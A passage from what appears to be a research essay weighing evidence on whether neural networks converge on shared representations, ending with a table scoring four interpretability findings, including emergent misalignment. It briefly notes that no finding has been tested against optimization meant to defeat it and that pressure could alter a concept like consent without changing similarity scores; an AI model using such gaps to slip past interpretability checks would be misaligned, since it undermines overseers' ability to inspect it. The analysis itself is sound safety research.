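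Part of the argument is that larger networks can look more alike by chance because they have more layers to compare. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each offer 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each offer 2,304. If the similarity scores were independent random noise, the best score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average in the smaller set and about 3.5 in the larger. After a correction for chance, overlap between neighbours still grows with model size, but the growth in a common measure of overall similarity largely disappears.

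Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove this growth when researchers apply it to the best match over all layers, so global convergence is still an open question. They also point out that the original hypothesis is a claim about the strongest kind of agreement, while its evidence concerns one of the weakest. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports an intermediate result, in which networks converge on which items connect to which, even across the whole collection, but the convergence weakens a good deal when the test also requires the distances to agree.

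*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for some convergence overwhelming, but says that people don't agree on what the networks are converging towards. The dispute is now about how much of their structure networks share, not whether they resemble each other more than chance would allow.

### The verdict on convergence

The hypothesis covers many architectures from the start, so it does well on that test, although networks trained on the same internet data may share the peculiarities of that data as well as those of the world. It also predicts a trend with capability and gives a reason for it. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) states this reason mathematically and concludes from a theorem that networks can converge on a shared representation if their tasks together cover the structure behind the data. The reason may not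 apply to a system that learns things people never wrote down, since it would have no other network to converge with.

The original claim was not very precise because it left open what "the same" means. Later papers have improved on this mainly by showing how much the answer depends on the measure. The hypothesis is of little use to designers before they build a system, because it doesn't identify any particular concept the system will have. An average over thousands of items can also hide a difference in the one that matters. For example, two networks could agree on about 99.9% of what they represent and differ on what counts as consent. Pressure on a system could change that concept without visibly affecting the score.

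Wentworth and Lorell already cite evidence that networks share concepts, and natural latents could explain which ones and why. With that connection, the finding supplies part of a principled understanding, though a less finished part than the finding about belief states. Using the theory to choose concepts before testing networks would help most. Researchers could build data in which one variable meets the two conditions for a natural latent and another does not, then check whether independently trained networks agree more reliably on the first than on the second.

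### The four verdicts together

| Test | Clock arithmetic and proofs | Belief states | Emergent misalignment | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than one architecture | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Growing capability | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Optimization against the finding | No | No | No | No |
| Use before the system exists | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Precision | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
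| Assumptions | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| **Verdict** | The proof method supplies a part | Supplies a part | Not yet a part | Supplies a part, if theory can identify the shared concepts |

The optimization test decides the outcome most often, because none of the four findings passes it. One reason is that researchers train a network for some ordinary purpose and then measure it, so nothing in the training rewards the network for defeating the measurement. Three of the findings have never faced a serious attempt to defeat them, and the proofs, which cover every possible input, allow too many exceptions to stop an adversary. Some of the failures might therefore become passes if researchers applied optimization pressure themselves, which they can already do with small networks whose correct answers they know.
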